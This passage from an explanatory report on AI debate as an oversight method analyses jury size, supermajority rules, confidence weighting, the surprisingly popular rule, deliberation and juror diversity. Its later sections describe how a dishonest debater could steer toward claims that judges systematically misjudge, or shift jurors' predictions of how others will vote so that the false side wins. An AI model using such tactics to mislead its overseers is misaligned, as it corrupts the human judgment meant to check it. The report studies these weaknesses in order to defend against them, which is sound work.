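Other projects aim to explain why people vote as they do. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures and note that decades of research on biased judgment have rarely been applied to how people assess open-ended text. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a plan to record complete debates, the evidence debaters use and judges' reasons for their decisions. A convener can't yet predict before the vote which debates will mislead a panel, but researchers might be able to with enough of these records.

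## Choosing the number of jurors, the voting rule and whether they discuss

The convener can use a pilot to estimate how accurate jurors are and how common misleading questions are, but can seldom use it to tell whether the real question is misleading. The convener therefore needs a panel size and voting rule that work well when jurors are right more than half the time and do limited harm when they are not.

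### Panel size when some questions mislead

The largest feasible panel is best when the jurors' accuracy on a question is above one half, and a single juror is best when it is below. When the convener doesn't know which applies, a moderate-sized panel often does better than either. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos showed this with simulations and mathematical analysis in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, a study of whether real committees, which rarely have more than 40 members, should be larger.

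The table shows this effect for the jurors from the earlier example, who judge 80% of dangerous products and 40% of safe ones correctly. It gives the percentage of majority verdicts that are correct when half the products are dangerous.

| Jurors | Dangerous products | Safe products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 35.2 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 31.7 | 63.0 |
| 11 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 61.7 |
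| 21 | 99.9 | 17.4 | 58.7 |
| 101 | >99.9 | 2.1 | 51.1 |

Five jurors do best, which fits the Santa Fe Institute's statement that groups of five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones. Galesic works at the institute. Adding the first few jurors raises accuracy on dangerous products faster than it lowers accuracy on safe ones, because jurors are right about 80% of dangerous products, far above one half, and 40% of safe products, only a little below it. Galesic and colleagues' result depends on this difference. If jurors were right about only 20% of safe products, every panel size would average 50% accuracy. If they were right even less often, larger panels would do better, but none would average more than 50%.

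The best size also depends on how common misleading questions are. If three quarters of the products were dangerous, a panel of 11 would do best and be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for an enormous panel. In *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), Galesic recommends moderate sizes for expert groups that face mostly easy tasks and a few difficult ones. But in the table five jurors beat one by only three points, so avoiding a very large panel matters more than finding the exact best size.

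Large groups may also focus too heavily on certain pieces of information, according to Princeton research reported in PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision-making* (2014). Jurors who all read the same transcript, for example, could all give too much weight to one vivid detail.

### Requiring more than a bare majority

A convener can require a larger majority and return no verdict when neither side gets it. The table shows how often a panel of 12 gives each result when a verdict needs nine votes. For comparison, the last column gives the percentage of wrong verdicts when a bare majority decides and a coin toss settles ties.

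| Accuracy of each juror (%) | Right verdict (%) | Wrong verdict (%) | No verdict (%) | Wrong by bare majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49.3 | 0.2 | 50.6 | 7.8 |
| 60 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 75.9 | 24.7 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 85.4 | 50.0 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| 29 | 0.1 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 93.3 |
| 20 | <0.1 | 79.5 | 20.5 | 98.8 |

When juror accuracy is near one half, the nine-vote rule prevents most wrong verdicts because the panel usually reaches no verdict. At 40% accuracy, the panel returns a wrong verdict 22.5% of the time instead of 75.3%. The rule protects less when accuracy is far below one half, and at 20% accuracy the panel still returns a wrong verdict about four times out of five. When a below-chance panel does reach a verdict, it is usually wrong (94% of the time at 40% accuracy).

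Suppose the convener knows only that jurors are 60% accurate on three quarters of questions and 40% accurate on the rest. A bare majority is then right 63% of the time. The nine-vote rule gives a verdict in about a quarter of cases, and 72% of those verdicts are right. Requiring unanimity would raise that share only to 75%, because a lopsided vote can't show whether the question is one on which jurors are 60% accurate or 40% accurate.

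A larger panel with the same three-quarters threshold makes fewer mistakes when juror accuracy is near one half. With 120 jurors and 90 votes needed, the chance of a wrong verdict is less than one in 1,000 at 40% accuracy. It rises to about 19% at 29% accuracy and 93% at 20%. In a large panel, the threshold therefore prevents most wrong verdicts unless more than about three quarters of jurors lean towards the wrong answer.

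The convener must also decide what happens if the jurors reach no verdict. If the existing policy continues, the debater defending it needs only four of the 12 votes to keep it. Sending the question to experts or holding a new debate avoids giving one side this advantage.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Weighting votes in proportion to jurors' confidence helps when the jurors who are right are also more confident. Suppose 60% of jurors are right and report 75% confidence on average, while the others report 65%. Weighting raises the right answer's share of the vote from 60% to 63%. On a misleading question, however, the popular wrong answer tends to attract the more confident jurors, as Koriat found. If 40% of jurors are right with 65% average confidence and 60% are wrong with 75%, weighting lowers the right answer's share from 40% to 37%.

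To win, those 40% would have to be one and a half times as confident as the others, for example 90% against 60%. On a question with two answers, confidence normally runs from 50% to 100%, so proportional weights cannot overturn a majority of more than two to one. Log-odds weights can, but they give great power to anyone who overstates their confidence, since one juror who reports 99% outweighs eleven who report 60%.

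A convener can instead ignore votes below a confidence cut-off, but this may discard most of them. In Carro and colleagues' data, a cut-off of 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75% but kept only 28% of judgments. If the convener doesn't know whether accuracy is above one half, weighting votes by confidence is safe only when a pilot has shown that jurors who are right are more confident than those who are wrong, even on questions most people get wrong.

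### The "surprisingly popular" rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority without an answer key:

1. Each juror votes for an answer.
2. Each juror also predicts what percentage of the panel will choose each answer.
3. The convener averages the predictions.
4. The answer that gets more votes than predicted wins, even if most jurors voted against it.

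The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree, while those who say no usually know about Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict more yes votes than are cast, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, yes votes exceed the predictions, so the rule keeps the majority's answer, which is correct.

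The predictions add information that votes and confidence don't contain. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model in which two questions produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite answers. On both, 67% vote yes, the yes voters are 67% sure and the no voters are 83% sure. In the Philadelphia version, people know that 95% would vote yes if the statement were true and 67% if it were false. They don't know which is the case, so their predictions fall between the two and average 81%. The actual yes vote of 67% is lower than predicted, so "no" wins. In the Columbia version, 67% would vote yes if the statement were true and 17% if it were false. The predictions average 42%, below the actual 67%, so "yes" wins.

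Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. They asked people about state capitals and general knowledge, had dermatologists judge whether skin lesions were malignant, and had art professionals and lay people estimate the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. On the 290 items for which people had stated their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than confidence weighting. These figures imply that confidence weighting made about 15% fewer errors than majority voting.

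The art-price judgments included a clear case of jurors performing below chance. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Professionals know that most artworks are cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The alternative rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

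The gain on general knowledge was only 14%. People in that study, recruited online, predicted a split between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, which made it hard to overturn a majority. Prelec and colleagues point out that people who find the prediction too hard tend to guess 50–50, which moves the result towards ordinary majority voting. Lay jurors may do the same.

The proof assumes that jurors answer honestly, understand how the vote would go if each answer were true, and together hold enough evidence to identify the right answer. If the evidence is misleading, the rule selects the answer that fits it best, which may be wrong. The rule can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one when jurors overestimate how many others agree with them. For example, if 80% vote for the correct answer but jurors predicted 85% on average, the rule selects the wrong answer.

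Debaters could exploit this last weakness. In the Philadelphia model, the false side has 67% of the votes but loses because jurors expected 81%. If its debater tells the jurors that hardly anyone will have the courage to accept its answer, and the average prediction falls to 60%, the false side wins without gaining any votes. The convener could forbid debaters from discussing what other people believe, though a skilled debater might still hint at it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and for surprisingly popular answers, a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum. The payments discourage jurors from lying about their predictions, but they don't help jurors whom a debater has misled.

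None of the human-judged debate experiments described earlier used the rule. For now, a convener could collect the predictions and investigate when the rule's answer differs from the majority's.

### Whether jurors should talk to one another

Discussion works best when one juror can prove the answer to the others, as on the logic problems that Mercier and Claidière used. For more ordinary disputes, the University of the West of Scotland's *Jurors aren't impartial*, by researchers who study serious criminal cases, argues that deliberation exposes harmful assumptions because it makes 12 people defend their reasoning to equals. This is a plausible way for a jury to correct its members, but it is hard to measure how often it happens because people rarely learn the true answer in a criminal case.

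The results were less favourable to discussion where researchers knew the answers. Discussion barely changed accuracy in Carro and colleagues' human groups. Koriat's pairs, judging geographical statements, gained about nine points where most people were right and lost about 13 where most were wrong. If a panel behaved the same way, discussion would raise its average accuracy as long as most people were wrong on fewer than about 41% of questions, but it would still make the panel less accurate on those questions.

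Requiring jurors to agree can make them even less accurate. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of an AI model reach a consensus after a debate, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even on panels where most judges held a true belief, it fell from 93% to 82%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time when they had to agree and 25% when they did not. People may give in less readily than these models, but a convener can avoid the risk by not requiring unanimity.

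The convener should collect private votes before any discussion and keep them. If the panel later changes its mind, the jurors' reasons will show whether someone produced a checkable argument or the minority merely gave in. The vote after discussion is the better one to count when the question has steps that jurors can verify, but the private votes are safer when it depends on unsupported facts or impressions.

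### Panels with different kinds of jurors

Diversity improves a panel if it brings together people who make different mistakes. Suppose half of people start with a wrong belief and half with a right one, and that after a debate the first group is right 44% of the time and the second 70%, the rates in the combined experiments of Carro and colleagues. A panel of 11 drawn at random from both groups is right 68% of the time. If the convener recruits the whole panel from one group without knowing which is mistaken, the panel is right 34% of the time with the first group and 92% with the second, an average of 63%. Mixing the groups therefore raises average accuracy by five points and avoids the risk of a panel that is right only 34% of the time.

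Mixing jurors helps much less when nearly everyone shares the misconception. If 80% of the population holds it, jurors on a random panel of 11 average 49% accuracy, and the panel reaches the right verdict about 48% of the time. Varying the jurors' ages or occupations doesn't help unless the misconception is less common in some of the groups.

AI models often make the same mistakes, so AI jurors provide less variety than the same number of independent jurors would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By the formula used earlier to discount votes in a pilot, these nine are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer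 than one, on average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

Using models from different developers is not enough to make jurors' errors independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries that mixed model families still did worse than independent errors would predict. Repeated votes from a single model added even less, with error correlations as high as 0.97. AI judges may also share a tendency to accept wrong solutions. In *SLMJury* (2026), such mistakes made up about 60–65% of the errors by the three best judges.

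Mixing people and AI models may make a panel more varied. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, the agreement rate between GPT-4o and the human judges implies a correlation of about 0.24 between their errors, so one person and one AI judge were equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. Among AI panels, Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when seven judges had different models and personas. With seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. But adding two AI models to a discussion did not help human participants more than talking to other people did. An AI juror built on the same model as the debaters is a particularly poor choice, because it may share a debater's false belief.

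### Debaters who search for a shared blind spot

The calculations so far treat the question as given, but a debater can also choose which claims to dispute, and so look for one that the panel will misjudge. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata study debates in which the disagreement narrows to smaller and smaller claims, as in the photograph example where it came down to one pixel. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate towards a judge's systematic errors, and a diverse jury may reduce this risk. In the abstract of a talk on the same idea, Voudouris adds that for a jury to help, its members' errors must be relatively uncorrelated.

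A simple calculation shows why this condition matters. Suppose the debater can choose among 100 claims and each juror misjudges 10% of them. A single judge will almost certainly misjudge at least one, so a debater who knows the judge well can nearly always win. If 11 jurors have unrelated blind spots, the chance that a majority misjudges a given claim is about 0.03%, and the chance that a majority misjudges at least one of the 100 is 3%. With 1,000 claims to choose from, that chance rises to 26%, but a panel of 21 would lower it to about 0.1%.

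If the jurors all misjudge the same claims, a panel of 11 is as easy to exploit as a single juror. Partial overlap in their errors is almost as dangerous. Suppose one claim in 100 misleads 80% of people. A set of 100 claims then has a 63% chance of containing at least one of these, and when the debater finds it, a panel of 11 votes the wrong way 99% of the time. Jurors like these could do very well on ordinary practice questions, because the misleading claims rarely come up unless someone looks for them.

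UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies this kind of systematic human error as a weakness of debate. To defend against a debater who searches for claims that most people misjudge, a convener would have to identify those claims and restrict the debaters' freedom to steer towards them.

### Why reversing the verdict is rarely an option

Reversing the verdicts of a panel that did badly in the pilot helps only if the real question is more likely than not to be misleading. Badly misled jurors usually produce a wrong majority, but most questions are not misleading, so the convener would need good evidence that this one is.

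Suppose jurors are right 29% of the time on a quarter of questions, the misleading ones, and 71% of the time on the rest. The convener has a test that flags 80% of the misleading questions and 20% of the others, perhaps by comparing the panel with a group that studied the source documents. Only 57% of flagged questions are then misleading, and reversing the panel's verdict on those flagged questions gives the right answer 56% of the time. The convener would do better to refer them to someone else. A much more accurate test would make reversal reliable, but evidence that strong would usually reveal the answer as well.

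Reversing the jury's verdict also changes how debaters and jurors behave. A debater who expects it will try to lose the vote, and jurors who hear of it may vote for the side they disbelieve. In training, reversal would reward models for arguments that fail to persuade. Few people on the losing side of a real dispute would accept a decision that most jurors had voted against.

Selective methods are more promising. The surprisingly popular rule overturns a majority only when the jurors' predictions give a reason to. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a method for deciding when to overrule the majority in a group of AI agents, based on their votes and their behavior during the debate. A convener would have to test any such method on human panels before relying on it.

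### Changes that make jurors more accurate

If a debate has badly misled the jurors, no voting rule can make up for it, so changes that make jurors more accurate are worth more than a better voting rule. Most of the obvious changes have not yet been tested directly with human jurors.

| Change | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Show each speaking order to half the panel | Not with people. Liu and colleagues never ran one story in both orders |
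| Let debaters use quotations that software has verified | Partly. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse without them |
| Tell jurors to concentrate on physical evidence | No. Liu and colleagues propose it |
| Give jurors a checklist | Not in AI debates. Similar aids have made the decisions of court judges more consistent |
| Allow one more rebuttal | With AI judges only, by Kenton and colleagues |
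| Refer some questions to experts | Not in the debate experiments |

Speaking order matters most for large panels. Suppose speaking order caused the whole gap that Liu and colleagues found, between 63% accuracy when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the convener of a 1,001-juror panel picks one order at random for everyone, the majority is almost always right when the true side speaks first and almost always wrong when it speaks second, so it is right about half the time. If half the jurors see each order, their average accuracy is 52% and the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 11 jurors, splitting the panel this way raises the majority's accuracy only from about 54% to 55%.

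Jurors whose written explanations after voting focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. But hardly anyone cited physical evidence in the two stories with the lowest accuracy, so the stories, rather than the jurors' method, may explain much of this gap. Michael and colleagues used a simpler aid, highlighting each verified quotation in yellow so that judges could see which words came from the story. A convener can easily do the same whenever the debaters share a source.

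Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that would have jurors assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to objections before voting. This could make jurors more consistent without making them more accurate, since a checklist could lead all of them to the same mistake. The convener should therefore run a pilot to compare accuracy with and without the checklist, including on questions that most people initially get wrong.

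Referring questions to experts works well only if the convener refers the right ones. Suppose the 12-person panel refers every question on which neither side gets at least nine votes, and the experts are right 90% of the time. If jurors are 60% accurate, the final answer is right 91% of the time, and the experts judge only three quarters of the questions. If jurors are 40% accurate, the final answer is right 70% of the time. At 29% accuracy it is right only 43% of the time, because the panel reaches many wrong verdicts with nine or more votes, and the experts never see those questions. When a pilot shows that a kind of question misleads jurors, the convener should send those questions to the experts before anyone votes.
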